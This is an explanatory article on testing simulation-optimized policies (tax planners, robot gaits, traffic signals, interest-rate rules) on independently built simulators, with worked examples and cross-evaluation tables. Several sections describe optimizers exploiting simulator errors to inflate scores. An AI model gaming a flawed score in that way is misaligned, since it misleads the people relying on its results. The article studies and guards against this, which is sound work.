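# Testing simulation-optimized policies on independently built held-out simulators

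## Why test a policy on a simulator it was not trained on

In a held-out simulator test, designers have a computer search for the policy that scores best in one simulator, then run that policy unchanged in a second simulator that other people built on different assumptions. If the policy still does well, its score probably did not depend on a peculiarity of the first simulator. If it does badly, the simulators differ in a way that matters to the policy, and the designers learn this before the policy affects anyone.

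### Simulators, agent models and policies

A policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action. Examples include a tax schedule, a central bank's formula for setting the interest rate, and a telephone system's strategy for choosing its next question. A simulator is a program that computes what happens to a population or a system under a given policy. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) add that interactions with a simulator are "consequence-free", meaning that they don't affect real taxpayers or robots. A designer can therefore run many copies at once, rewind to any moment and try several continuations from the same point. If the simulated system contains people, the simulator also needs an agent model, which determines how those people behave.

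*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses a simulated economy to design income taxes. Four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, which last 100 time steps each. Workers and planner both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that raised it. The workers' score is their after-tax income minus a penalty for effort. The planner's score is social welfare, for instance equality multiplied by productivity. Zheng and colleagues describe this process as comparing "billions of economic designs". With four workers, the winning tax schedule scored 12% higher on equality times productivity than a well-known formula from tax theory.

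The method is appealing because nobody could run that search on a real country. But the schedule it produced is odd. Marginal rates are highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, and the pattern changes when the map or the workers' positions change. Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules, and they interpret the quirks as a sign that the method adapts to its surroundings. They may be right, but a schedule that had adapted to a mistake in the program would look just as quirky and score just as well.

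### How the search finds errors

An invented example, much smaller than *The AI Economist*, shows how this happens. One run of the simulator (an episode) covers ten years. A worker earns 100 coins a year at full time but works less as the tax rate rises, dropping to half time at 50% and a tenth of the time at 90%, the highest rate allowed. The planner's score is total tax revenue. To save computing time, the programmer has the worker choose hours once, in response to the first year's rate, and keep them until the episode ends. This is an error, because real workers would reconsider their hours when the rate changed.

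The search first tries flat rates, and 50% is the best of them. At that rate, the worker earns 50 coins a year and pays 25, so the planner collects 250 over the episode. The error does no harm yet, because a flat rate gives the worker no reason to reconsider.

Then the search varies single years, and one candidate happens to charge 90% in year ten. The worker's hours are already fixed, so the worker still earns 50 coins and now pays 45 of them. Revenue rises to 270. The search does not represent why revenue rose, but it keeps the change and tries similar ones. Charging 90% in all of the last nine years raises revenue to 430. A low opening rate then becomes profitable, because it locks the worker into long hours. The search ends with no tax in year one and 90% in every later year.

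| Policy | Revenue with hours fixed for the episode | Revenue with hours chosen every year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in every year | 250 | 250 |
| 50%, then 90% in year ten | 270 | 234 |
| 50% in year one, then 90% | 430 | 106 |
| 0% in year one, then 90% | 810 | 81 |

The right-hand column shows how the same policies score with the error corrected. The winner looked more than three times as good as the flat tax but is about a third as good. This is called exploitation, meaning a gain in simulated score that comes from an error in the simulator and would vanish if the error were corrected. The damage starts with the first step, from 250 to 270, and grows as the search continues.

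Designers choose how much time simulated people get to adapt, and they sometimes get it wrong at first. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a tax simulation in which language prompts steer the planner. It reports that when the planner changed taxes every 5 or 10 steps, workers had too little time to adjust and welfare stalled below 65% of the optimum, while 128 steps gave them enough time. Because this flaw lowered the score, the designers had a reason to look for it, but a flaw that raises the score can be mistaken for success.

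In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's next state, then ran the policies in a physics model built separately by hand. Policies from three of Singh's own networks had simulated scores between 3.79 and 5.13, while a policy from the network published by the system's developers scored 2.07. In the physics model, the three high scorers fell in every episode and the low scorer fell in 10% of them. The recordings used to train Singh's networks contained 10,000 rows of walking and no falls, and at most 0.2% of the episodes those networks simulated ended in a fall. Singh had no robot to test on, so these results show only a difference between two programs. But the developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the physics model, so walking in that model is possible.

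### Why accuracy on past data is not enough

Checking a simulator against historical data before optimizing a policy on it is not enough. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic reason in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People adapt their behaviour to the policy they live under, so a model estimated under one policy captures their responses to that policy, and those responses may change when the policy does. Lucas concluded that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for comparing policies. In the invented tax example, if the country had only ever had a flat tax of 50%, the faulty simulator and the corrected one would fit its records equally well.

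Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids this problem because their simulated workers relearn their behaviour whenever taxes change. This removes one form of the problem, in which a behavioural curve is estimated once and then frozen. But the designers still choose how workers trade off income against effort and which actions they can take, and they assume that everyone is rational. If real people differ in any of these respects, they may also respond differently to a new tax. Zheng and colleagues leave robustness to gaps between simulation and reality for future work.

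There is also a mathematical way to put the point, and it does not depend on people at all. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, state it as a version of the "simulation lemma" that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002:

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon(h_t,a_t)\right]$$

The left side is the gap between a policy π's expected real and simulated scores. Scores range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, and an episode has H steps. The simulator's one-step error after history $h_t$ and action $a_t$ is $\varepsilon(h_t,a_t)$, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any next event. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the situations that π reaches in the real world.

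To prove the bound, we start reality and the simulator from the same point. The policy acts the same way in both as long as their histories agree. With the most favourable pairing of random draws, the chance that the histories diverge at each step is ε. Once they diverge, the scores can differ by at most $R_{\max}$. Adding up the chances of divergence gives the bound. The argument also works with reality and the simulator swapped, so we can also count the visits inside the simulator, where the search takes place.

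The bound weights the simulator's error in each situation by how often the policy visits it. Suppose that an episode has 100 steps, that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the simulator is perfect except in one situation, where its one-step error is 0.5. The old policy enters that situation in one step out of a thousand, so the bound is 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is small relative to the score range. A new policy that enters it in one step out of ten raises the bound to 5, which guarantees nothing because two scores can differ by at most 1. The simulator is the same in both cases, and its average error on data from the old policy is a negligible 0.0005 per step.

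A bound is only an upper limit, and a policy could pass through the faulty situation without gaining anything from it. An optimizer makes this unlikely, because among the policies that reach that situation, it keeps the ones that benefit from the fault. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be right 99% of the time on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They also prove that finding the policy with the worst gap between simulator and reality has the same form as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the one-step error as the reward, which suggests that the methods used to find good policies are also well suited to finding a simulator's mistakes.

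For a second result, Singh adjusted the published network on new data and tested 18 of the adjusted copies. On recordings of a competent policy walking, all 18 predicted the robot's state more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained on 13 of the copies failed. The accuracy check covered only states that a competent walking policy reaches, and a policy in training reaches other states.

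In principle, one could measure the simulator's errors in the situations the new policy leads to. Dann and colleagues propose a remedy along these lines, which trains the simulator against an adversary that searches for its weak points and collects data there. That may be practical for a robot arm, but for a tax system it would mean trying out the doubtful taxes on the public. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors in their own simulator, and they state that their bound therefore gives no numerical guarantee.

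### What a second simulator can reveal

The search optimizes the policy on the training simulator. A held-out simulator plays no part in optimizing, tuning or selecting the policy. If a team optimizes five tax schedules on one simulator and uses another to pick the best of the five, the second simulator is no longer held out, because it helped select the policy. In the test, the team runs the frozen policy on the held-out simulator alongside a baseline policy, usually the one already in force. Without the baseline, a low score might only mean that policies generally score lower on the second simulator.

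An easier check is to rerun the training simulator with new random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as who receives which skill or when a recession comes. This shows whether the policy was lucky in its draws, but it doesn't change the rules of the simulated world. In the tax example, the worker's hours stay fixed under every seed, so every rerun would produce the same 810 coins.

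This happened in *Memphis*, where Ahmed and Khalil had a language model manage two real workers assembling desk lamps in Cairo. They used the record to build a simulation of the task in which the same model also plays the workers and the shops. They redrew the unobserved facts about the city for each of five seeds, and a separate model audited every trial. Technicians in Cairo had missed 3 of 5 promised times, but the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of theirs, because the file of facts behind every seed allowed only one technician, in another part of the city, to be late. No audit could catch this, since each simulated technician did what the file specified. Ahmed and Khalil noticed it when they compared the simulated and real rates of setbacks. They estimated its effect at 0.04 to 2.3 lamps per trial, depending on how long a delay lasts, in trials that delivered about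 nine lamps.

Designers can find such an error directly if they have a real record to compare against. They often have no record of a new policy in use, so they test it on a second simulator instead. Builders who made their own assumption about whether technicians are punctual might have exposed the mistake, but they might also have made the same assumption.

A partial test replaces only the agent model. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) keeps the economy of *The AI Economist* and scores tax policies on taxpayers with other motives, including adversarial and risk-averse ones. Policies trained against a deliberately varied sample of behaviour came within a standard error of the best result on every type of taxpayer. This is good evidence that the policies can handle different taxpayer motives, but little evidence that they can handle changes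 to the rest of the program, such as the markets or the tax calendar, which stayed the same.

### Where the practice comes from, and its names

The idea dates to at least 1988, before the software that now makes it urgent. That year, the economist Bennett McCallum proposed testing a monetary rule in several models of the economy because economists could not agree on a single model. In 2005, dialogue researchers trained conversation strategies on one simulated user and tested them on others. From 2018, swarm robotics researchers tuned controllers in one simulator and tested them in a second that stood in for reality.

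Terms for this practice vary by field. Economists refer to a rule's robustness across models, and dialogue researchers usually say cross-model evaluation. The swarm researchers call their second simulator a pseudo-reality, while other roboticists refer to sim-to-sim transfer. From here on, cross-evaluation means the fullest form of the practice, which is training a policy on each of several simulators and scoring every policy on all of them.

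The economists' version and the machine-learning version have recently begun to merge. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) connect six macroeconomic models through one interface and let a language model choose the monetary or fiscal actions. They plan to compare training on one model with training on several by testing on held-out models, which they call "cross-simulator transfer". They expect the broader training to help on the held-out models, but not to remove the errors in the models themselves. The tables for these runs contain no numbers yet.

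## Moving a learned policy into a second simulator

A policy that sets rates for seven income brackets cannot run in a simulator whose government has only a sales tax. To run a frozen policy in a second simulator, a team has to match the two simulators on what information the policy receives, which actions it can take, how much time passes between actions, the units of each quantity and the measure of success. A missing tax stops the program at once, but most other mismatches let it run and produce a plausible but invalid score.

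### What has to match

An input with the same name can mean different things in two simulators. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) extended the AI Economist from taxes to the COVID-19 pandemic. In its simulator, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. choose how strictly to restrict public life, while the federal government chooses how much money to pay people directly. The states' policies receive the number of "recovered" people, which by a convention of epidemic modelling includes the dead. Another simulator might count the dead separately. The policies also receive the number of days since the simulation began, and they learned to loosen restrictions as that number grows. This simulator starts in March 2020, so day 200 is in October 2020, but in another simulator day 200 might be in the first month of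 an outbreak. Trott and colleagues suggest that designers may want to weaken or remove this input.

The same action can also have different effects in the two simulators. The AI Economist returns all tax revenue to the workers in equal shares. If a second simulator uses the revenue to pay off government debt, the same tax rates help poor workers much less. A lower score there is therefore not evidence of an error in the first simulator.

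A different time step can change the units of a policy's inputs and make the policy act incorrectly. Suppose that a rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for each point of annual inflation. When inflation goes from 2% to 4% a year, the rate rises by 3 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. A simulator that runs in quarters may report inflation per quarter, which goes from about 0.5% to 1%. Without a conversion, the rule raises the rate by only 0.75 points while annual inflation rises by 2. Borrowing then becomes cheaper after adjusting for inflation, which stimulates the economy when the rule was meant to cool it. Economists write monetary rules only in variables that all their models share, so that no inputs are missing, but they still have to convert the units.

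Two policies can swap ranks in a second simulator because it reports a different measure of success, even if everything else matches and neither policy exploits an error. Zheng and colleagues compared two baseline tax policies: the Saez formula, which is well known in tax theory, and a schedule modelled on US federal income tax. The Saez formula always scored higher on workers' utility weighted toward the poor, but it often scored lower on equality times productivity. The same problem arises in traffic signal control. In *LibSignal*, Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022) warn that a signal policy's score can depend heavily on what counts as a queuing car, and they recommend travel time because it leaves less room for such choices.

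### Repairs for a missing input

The second simulator often lacks an input that the policy needs. The policy can be retrained without that input in the training simulator, sometimes with no loss of performance. In a 2020 version of the AI Economist, the planner received the whole map. Zheng and colleagues left the map out in 2021, after it made no difference in pilot experiments. But the retrained policy is a different policy. If the original used the removed input to exploit an error in the training simulator, the retrained policy may pass a test that the original would have failed. Feeding the original policy a constant in place of the missing input avoids retraining, but the policy then receives combinations of inputs that may never have occurred in training, and its output may be arbitrary.

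A team can also build a translation layer, a program between the policy and the second simulator that converts units and fills in missing quantities. But a substitute can behave differently from the original quantity. In the AI Economist's simulator, a higher tax rate on the second-highest bracket leads the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowers their prices. A planner trained there could learn to cut that rate when wood is cheap. Suppose the translation layer replaces the price of wood with an index of construction costs. If cheap imports lower those costs in the second simulator, the planner cuts the tax even though the tax didn't cause the fall, and the policy fails because of the translation. It is also a mistake to keep adjusting the layer until the policy scores well, because the second simulator has then helped to tune the policy and is no longer held out.

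The third repair is distillation, which replaces the policy with a simpler rule that imitates it. A neural network that changes tax rates every year might become a fixed schedule set at the network's average rates. The simpler rule is easier to move, but it may leave out the behavior the test was meant to examine, such as the yearly changes in rates.

The invented tax example from the previous section shows how. The winning policy there, no tax in year one and 90% afterwards, raised 810 coins only because of the error in the simulator. Distilling it to its average rate gives a constant tax of 81%. If hours fall in a straight line as the tax rises, a worker facing that rate earns 19 coins a year and pays about 15.4, or 154 over ten years. The distilled rule transfers perfectly, raising 154 coins in both simulators, but only because distillation removed the change in rates that exploited the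 error.

Teams can catch this by scoring the repaired policy in the training simulator before they move it. If $J_A$ and $J_B$ are scores in the training and held-out simulators, π is the original policy and π′ the repaired one, then

$$J_A(\pi)-J_B(\pi')=\left[J_A(\pi)-J_A(\pi')\right]+\left[J_A(\pi')-J_B(\pi')\right]$$

The first bracket is the drop in score from the repair, and the second is the change on transfer. In the example, they are 656 and 0. Without the middle score, the team would see only a fall from 810 to 154 and would probably blame it on the change of simulator.

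### What could leave the AI Economist's world

Gather-Trade-Build, the world of the AI Economist, is a 25-by-25 grid in the version with four workers. Building a house takes one unit of wood and one of stone and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Less skilled workers mostly gather materials and sell them to more skilled ones, who build. The planner's neural network receives information about the workers and their market, but not the workers' skill levels. It also has a memory of earlier inputs.

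| Part of the tax policy | In Gather-Trade-Build | In another economic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0% to 100% in steps of 5, for each of seven brackets | Usable if there is an income tax with brackets |
| Bracket limits | About 10 to 510 coins | Usable after conversion, for instance to multiples of average income |
| Redistribution | Equal payments to all workers at the end of each tax year | Usable if the government can make such payments |
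| Information on workers | Coins, wood and stone held by each worker, and last year's incomes | Incomes may exist, but not for the same four or ten workers; wood and stone probably don't |
| Information on markets | Prices, past trades and open orders for wood and stone | Needs a substitute |
| Memory | A summary of all earlier inputs | Unusable without those inputs |
| Welfare measure | Equality times productivity, computed from coins | Usable wherever individual incomes are available |

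A team could therefore move the tax schedule to a second simulator, but moving the network that sets it would require at least a translation layer for most of its inputs. Moving the schedule alone would test whether those seven rates work elsewhere, but not whether the planner can adjust them from year to year, an ability that is much of what the training produced.

Zheng and colleagues ran their method in more than one economy. In a much simpler one, 100 workers each choose their hours once, and theory gives the best tax. The learned rates were very close to that optimum. They also used two map layouts and several starting positions for the workers. But they optimized taxes separately for each economy, so these results are about the training method and do not show how a policy learned in one economy performs in another.

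### The test with human workers

In the 2020 version of the work, Zheng and colleagues came closest to a transfer test by replacing the simulated workers with people. They recruited US participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each group was to play four five-minute episodes under four tax systems in random order: no taxes, the US federal schedule, the Saez formula's average rates and a learned schedule. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, which increased with their after-tax income and decreased with the number of houses they had to build to earn it.

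Moving the policy required all three kinds of repair. The designers distilled the planner into one fixed schedule, which they called "Camelback" after its shape. They removed trading because none of the trading screens they tried was usable enough. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the designers kept the tax rates unchanged but divided the bracket limits in every tax system by three so that incomes would still reach every bracket.

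In the first batch of 51 usable episodes, Camelback did about as well on equality times productivity as the Saez formula and the US schedule, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch of 60, it did significantly better than all three on welfare weighted towards the poor. This is encouraging because people behaved quite differently from the simulated workers. For example, they often blocked one another's way to wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

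However, the result doesn't show that the planner's original advantage survived. In the 2020 simulator, the full planner beat the Saez formula by 16% on equality times productivity, but Camelback was only competitive with the formula even there, so distillation may explain why it had no lead with people. Zheng and colleagues also report that planners with more random behaviour had transferred less well, which suggests that earlier trials with people influenced their choice of schedule. Participants could see on screen how many more houses would be profitable to build, which probably made them act more like the rational workers in the simulator. The analysis left out 14 of 125 episodes, those with total income below 1,000 coins, because some players had lost their connection or stood still. The same rule would also exclude episodes in which a tax made people stop working.

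### Sensitivity tests and later planners

Trott and colleagues instead tested their pandemic policies by changing numbers inside the simulator. These policies are easier to inspect than a neural network because each state's policy chooses among ten levels of restriction, and the log-probability of each level is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the inputs. With the simulator fitted to data from 2020, the learned policies raised the federal government's welfare measure, which combines deaths and economic output, by 4.7% compared with the policies governments actually used. The measure rose for 33 of the 51 state-level governments.

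The sensitivity test varied two numbers without retraining the policies: how strongly restrictions reduce infections, from 85% to 115% of the fitted value, and how strongly they raise unemployment, from 50% to 150%. The learned policies kept their advantage for most combinations of these values and lost it only where the changes were large.

But every cell of the grid shares the rest of the program. The virus never crosses a state line, there is only one variant, vaccines give complete protection, and people never tire of restrictions. A second team might have made any of these assumptions differently. The comparison also favours the learned policies because they respond to the changed conditions, as real governments would have, while the baseline repeats the decisions of 2020 and 2021.

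As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a result from freezing a learned economic planner and scoring it in an economy that another team built. This holds for planners based on language models as well as those trained like the AI Economist. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* changed only the taxpayers, and Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal have yet to report transfer scores for their six macroeconomic models. So nobody knows how much of the AI Economist's 12% gain in the 2021 version depends on details of Gather-Trade-Build.

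### Traffic signals in CityFlow and SUMO

Research on traffic signals has made more progress, partly because any detailed traffic simulator includes lanes, vehicles and signal phases. A phase is the set of movements that have a green light. A signal policy typically receives the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase, then chooses the next phase.

The two common traffic simulators, SUMO and CityFlow, come from different teams. The German Aerospace Center develops SUMO, as *MoveLight* (2024) notes. Zhang and Ding (2019) presented CityFlow, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, because SUMO was too slow for large road networks, and they report that CityFlow is more than twenty times faster. For some years researchers mostly used one or the other. In a table of 21 learned methods that Mei and colleagues compiled, 11 papers used SUMO, 10 used CityFlow and none used both.

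*LibSignal* is a software library that converts road maps and traffic flows between the formats of SUMO and CityFlow and gives policies the same inputs and actions in both simulators. Mei and colleagues also changed some of SUMO's settings to make it more like CityFlow, for instance by stopping drivers from changing their route during a trip. Some differences remain. Cars in SUMO slow down at random as they approach a signal, and they also slow down for pedestrian signals, which CityFlow doesn't have.

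To check the conversion, Mei and colleagues ran three fixed rules in both simulators. One gives each phase a set time, and the other two, SOTL and MaxPressure, respond to traffic. None of the rules is learned, so any change in their scores comes from the simulators and the conversion between them.

| Road network | Rule | Average travel time in CityFlow (seconds) | In SUMO (seconds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
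| Single intersection | Fixed times | 924 | 533 | −42% |
| | SOTL | 212 | 155 | −27% |
| | MaxPressure | 304 | 138 | −55% |
| Artificial 4×4 grid | Fixed times | 180 | 195 | +8% |
| | SOTL | 188 | 208 | +11% |
| | MaxPressure | 143 | 144 | +1% |
| Hangzhou, 4×4 | Fixed times | 689 | 535 | −22% |
| | SOTL | 354 | 387 | +9% |
| | MaxPressure | 365 | 350 | −4% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the rules is consistent across simulators after calibration, but their figures support this only in part. The order is the same on the grid, but at the single intersection and in Hangzhou, SOTL beats MaxPressure in CityFlow and loses to it in SUMO, which is called a rank inversion. For an intersection in Cologne, which the table above leaves out, they give two incompatible pairs of results for SOTL: 51 and 50 seconds, and 1,359 and 278 seconds. The lower pair is identical to the figures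 for a learned policy, so it is probably a copying error.

*LibSignal* also reports scores for learned methods in both simulators, but Mei and colleagues trained the methods anew in each one, so the scores don't measure transfer between simulators. They also state that the paper does not cover transfer from simulation to reality. On a road with three intersections in Cologne, MPLight had the shortest travel time of any method in CityFlow, at 53 seconds. In SUMO, its travel time was 96 seconds, compared with 60 for MaxPressure. This may mean that MPLight learns less well in SUMO.

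In *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, Da, Mei and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in CityFlow and moved it unchanged into SUMO, which stood in for the real world. The policy did worse in SUMO on all five measures: travel time and delay went up, queues grew, fewer vehicles reached their destinations, and the score it was trained to maximize fell.

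Da and colleagues used SUMO's default settings and four harder ones, which represent light trucks, heavy trucks, rain and snow. In snow, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6 and take half a second longer to start. The harder settings change both the simulator and the driving conditions, and slow vehicles would lengthen trips under any signal policy. Even with default settings, a longer travel time is hard to interpret without a baseline policy, since travel times under the fixed rules in the table changed by between −55% and +11%, although those rules were not learned in either simulator.

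Their proposed remedy, grounded action transformation, comes from robotics and is a translation layer that works during training. It consists of two neural networks. The first, f, learns from SUMO data to predict what traffic will look like after the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The second, h, learns from CityFlow data which action produces a given change there. CityFlow then carries out a substitute for the chosen action:

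$$\hat{a}=h\big(f(s,a),\,s\big)$$

Suppose a green light clears six vehicles in CityFlow but only three in SUMO, where they are heavy trucks. The first network predicts that three vehicles will leave, and the second looks for a CityFlow phase that lets about three leave. CityFlow runs that phase, so the policy trains on something closer to SUMO's traffic without changing CityFlow's code. There may be no good substitute, though, because the policy has only eight phases to choose from.

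The layer can also make things worse. A policy in training takes unusual actions, for which the two neural networks have little data, and a bad substitute action can widen the gap between the simulators. Da and colleagues have the layer estimate its own uncertainty and keep the original action when that uncertainty exceeds its recent average. They report that this significantly improves performance in SUMO. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) extends the approach to road networks where several traffic signals learn, again transferring policies from CityFlow to SUMO, with rain and snow.

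The improved policies have not had a held-out test, however, because their training procedure collects data in SUMO and uses it to correct CityFlow. That is reasonable if the aim is to adapt a policy to the place where it will run. But of the policies Da and colleagues scored in SUMO, only the unchanged one was trained without SUMO data. They would need a third simulator to test the adapted policies in the same way.

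## Scoring the policy and explaining a failure

After running a frozen policy in the held-out simulator, the team has to interpret the difference between its scores there and in the training simulator. If the held-out score is lower, the policy may have exploited an error in the training simulator. It could also be that every policy scores lower in the held-out simulator, or that the two groups of builders disagree about an unsettled fact. Telling these cases apart takes several measures and usually further experiments.

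### The measures

Write $J_A(\pi)$ and $J_B(\pi)$ for the scores of policy π in the training simulator A and the held-out simulator B, and $\pi_0$ for the baseline policy. The simplest measure is the raw drop:

$$D(\pi)=J_A(\pi)-J_B(\pi)$$

The gain over the baseline compares two policies within one simulator S, which can be A or B:

$$G_S(\pi)=\frac{J_S(\pi)-J_S(\pi_0)}{J_S(\pi_0)}$$

Regret compares the policy with the best policy of the same kind in that simulator. If Π is the set of allowed policies, such as all flat tax rates, then

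$$R_S(\pi)=\frac{J_S^*-J_S(\pi)}{J_S^*},\qquad J_S^*=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}J_S(\pi')$$

The condition for a rank inversion between two policies, π and π′, is

$$\big[J_A(\pi)-J_A(\pi')\big]\,\big[J_B(\pi)-J_B(\pi')\big]<0$$

These formulas assume that scores are positive and that higher is better. Economists often minimize a loss instead, in which case regret is the percentage by which a policy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If scores are averages over random runs, the team also has to check that the differences are larger than chance would produce, because a rank inversion may be noise.

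To calculate regret, the team must search for the best policy in B. This doesn't spoil the test as long as the policy under test stays the same. However, the search may find a policy that scores well only because of an error in B. Suppose the held-out simulator were the faulty one from the invented example, where workers fix their hours for ten years. Its best policy raises 810 coins, so the sensible flat tax of 50%, which raises 250, would have a regret of 69%. The gain over the baseline doesn't depend on a search in B, which is a good reason to report it alongside regret.

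### A disputed tax rate

Suppose a government wants to raise as much revenue as possible from the top bracket of its income tax. Two teams build simulators that differ only in the elasticity, e, which measures how strongly high earners' incomes respond to the tax rate, t. If the share of extra income that high earners keep, 1 − t, falls by 1%, their income falls by about e%, so each person's income is proportional to $(1-t)^e$.

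High incomes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people who earn more than x is proportional to $x^{-a}$. With a = 1.5, about 35% as many people earn over 2 million as earn over 1 million. In such a distribution, multiplying every income by s multiplies the total income above a fixed limit by $s^a$. When incomes shrink, some people drop out of the bracket and the rest have less income in it. Taxable income in the top bracket is therefore proportional to $(1-t)^{ae}$. If the bracket would contain 100 coins of income without the tax, revenue is

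$$J(t)=100\,t\,(1-t)^{ae}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate, 1/(1 + ae). This is about 87% in simulator A, where e is 0.1, and about 53% in simulator B, where e is 0.6. The baseline is the existing rate, 40%.

| Tax rate | Revenue in A | Revenue in B | Gain in A | Gain in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (baseline) | 37.0 | 25.3 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 6% |
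| 53% (best in B) | 47.1 | 26.9 | +27% | +6% | 27% | 0 |
| 87% (best in A) | 64.1 | 13.9 | +73% | −45% | 0 | 48% |

A team that trained in A would propose a rate of 87%. This rate beats the baseline by 73% in A but falls 45% below it in B, which is a rank inversion. Its regret in B is 48%.

The raw drop can make a good policy look bad. The 53% rate beats the baseline in both simulators, yet its revenue is about 20 coins lower in B than in A, while the baseline's is only 12 coins lower. Revenue is lower in B at every rate, because people there respond more strongly to the tax. To correct for this, the team can subtract the baseline's drop from the policy's drop, which leaves the part of the gain that did not transfer:

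$$D(\pi)-D(\pi_0)=\big[J_A(\pi)-J_A(\pi_0)\big]-\big[J_B(\pi)-J_B(\pi_0)\big]$$

For the 87% rate, this is 50 − 12 = 38 coins, because a gain of 27 coins in A became a loss of 11 in B.

Whether the 87% rate exploits an error depends on the real value of e. If e is 0.6, A is wrong and the 73% gain comes from that error. If e is 0.1, B is wrong and rejecting the 87% rate would cost the government a lot of revenue. The scores are the same in both cases, so the test can't show whether the rate exploits an error.

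It does make the question much narrower, though. The 87% rate beats the 40% rate whenever e is below about 0.34, so the government only needs to know whether the real value is below that. Even that may be hard to find out. Lucas's warning applies because estimates of e come from past tax changes, and few of those would have been as large as a jump from 40% to 87%.

### Interest-rate rules in three economies

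A cross-evaluation table has one row for each policy and one column for each simulator, so a column compares policies under the same conditions and a row shows how one policy transfers. Raw scores may not be comparable across columns, so each cell should also give the gain or regret.

Economists have made such tables for interest-rate rules. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, used three models of the US economy. In the forward-looking model, current inflation and output depend on people's expectations, including about what the central bank will do. In the backward-looking model, they depend on past inflation, output and interest rates, and not on expectations about future policy. The intermediate model includes expectations, but spending also depends on what households are used to, and 26% of consumption comes from households that follow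 a rule of thumb.

The central bank wants to minimize

$$L=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(y)+\phi\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta i)$$

Here p is inflation, y is the output gap (how far output is from the level the economy can sustain), and Δi is the quarterly change in the interest rate. The weights λ and φ set how much the bank values stable output and stable interest rates relative to stable inflation. Economists disagree about these weights. One common assumption about wage and price contracts implies that λ is about 0.01, and another implies about 1. Levin and Williams therefore repeated the analysis for 12 combinations of weights.

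Their main rules have three coefficients:

$$i_t=\rho\,i_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,\bar p_t+\alpha\,\bar p_t+\beta\,y_t$$

The interest rate depends on last quarter's rate, average inflation over the past year ($\bar p_t$) and the output gap. For each model, Levin and Williams found the coefficients with the lowest loss, then ran the resulting rule in the other two. The table gives the results for λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. Each cell shows the loss and, in brackets, how far it exceeds the lowest loss any rule can achieve in that model. More complex rules count towards that minimum, so a rule shows a small excess even in its own model.

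| What the rule minimizes | ρ, α, β | Forward-looking model | Intermediate model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the forward-looking model | 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 10.0 (4%) | 28.8 (48%) | unstable |
| Loss in the intermediate model | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | 12.0 (24%) | 21.4 (10%) | 77.3 (581%) |
| Loss in the backward-looking model | 0.1, 1.5, 1.5 | 14.4 (50%) | 25.8 (32%) | 11.5 (1%) |
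| Average loss | 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 | 12.1 (26%) | 22.5 (15%) | 12.7 (12%) |
| Largest loss | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 | 12.3 (27%) | 21.5 (10%) | 21.5 (89%) |

Levin and Williams use a historical benchmark instead of a baseline rule. With these weights, the loss in the 1970s, a decade of high inflation, was about 125% higher than in the 1990s. They consider an excess loss of 25% or even 50% satisfactory and one far above 100% unacceptable.

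For all 12 combinations of weights, the rule from the forward-looking model destabilizes the backward-looking model, making inflation and output fluctuate more and more without limit. The rule from the backward-looking model transfers much better, with an excess of 50% in the forward-looking model and 32% in the intermediate one, so failure in one direction doesn't imply failure in the other.

Some of these problems would not have shown up in the raw losses. Levin and Williams also tested the best rule of any form for each model. The rule optimized for the intermediate model had a loss of 19.5 in that model and 19.0 in the backward-looking model, so its raw loss improved slightly. But 19.0 is 68% above the lowest possible loss in the backward-looking model, which is 11.3.

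Some failures have no numerical score. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, made a similar table for five models and marked some cells "ME", for multiple equilibria. In those cells the rule allows several self-fulfilling outcomes, so inflation may rise simply because people expect it to. Leaving such cells blank, or averaging only the remaining ones, would make a dangerous rule look safe.

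### Why the rules failed

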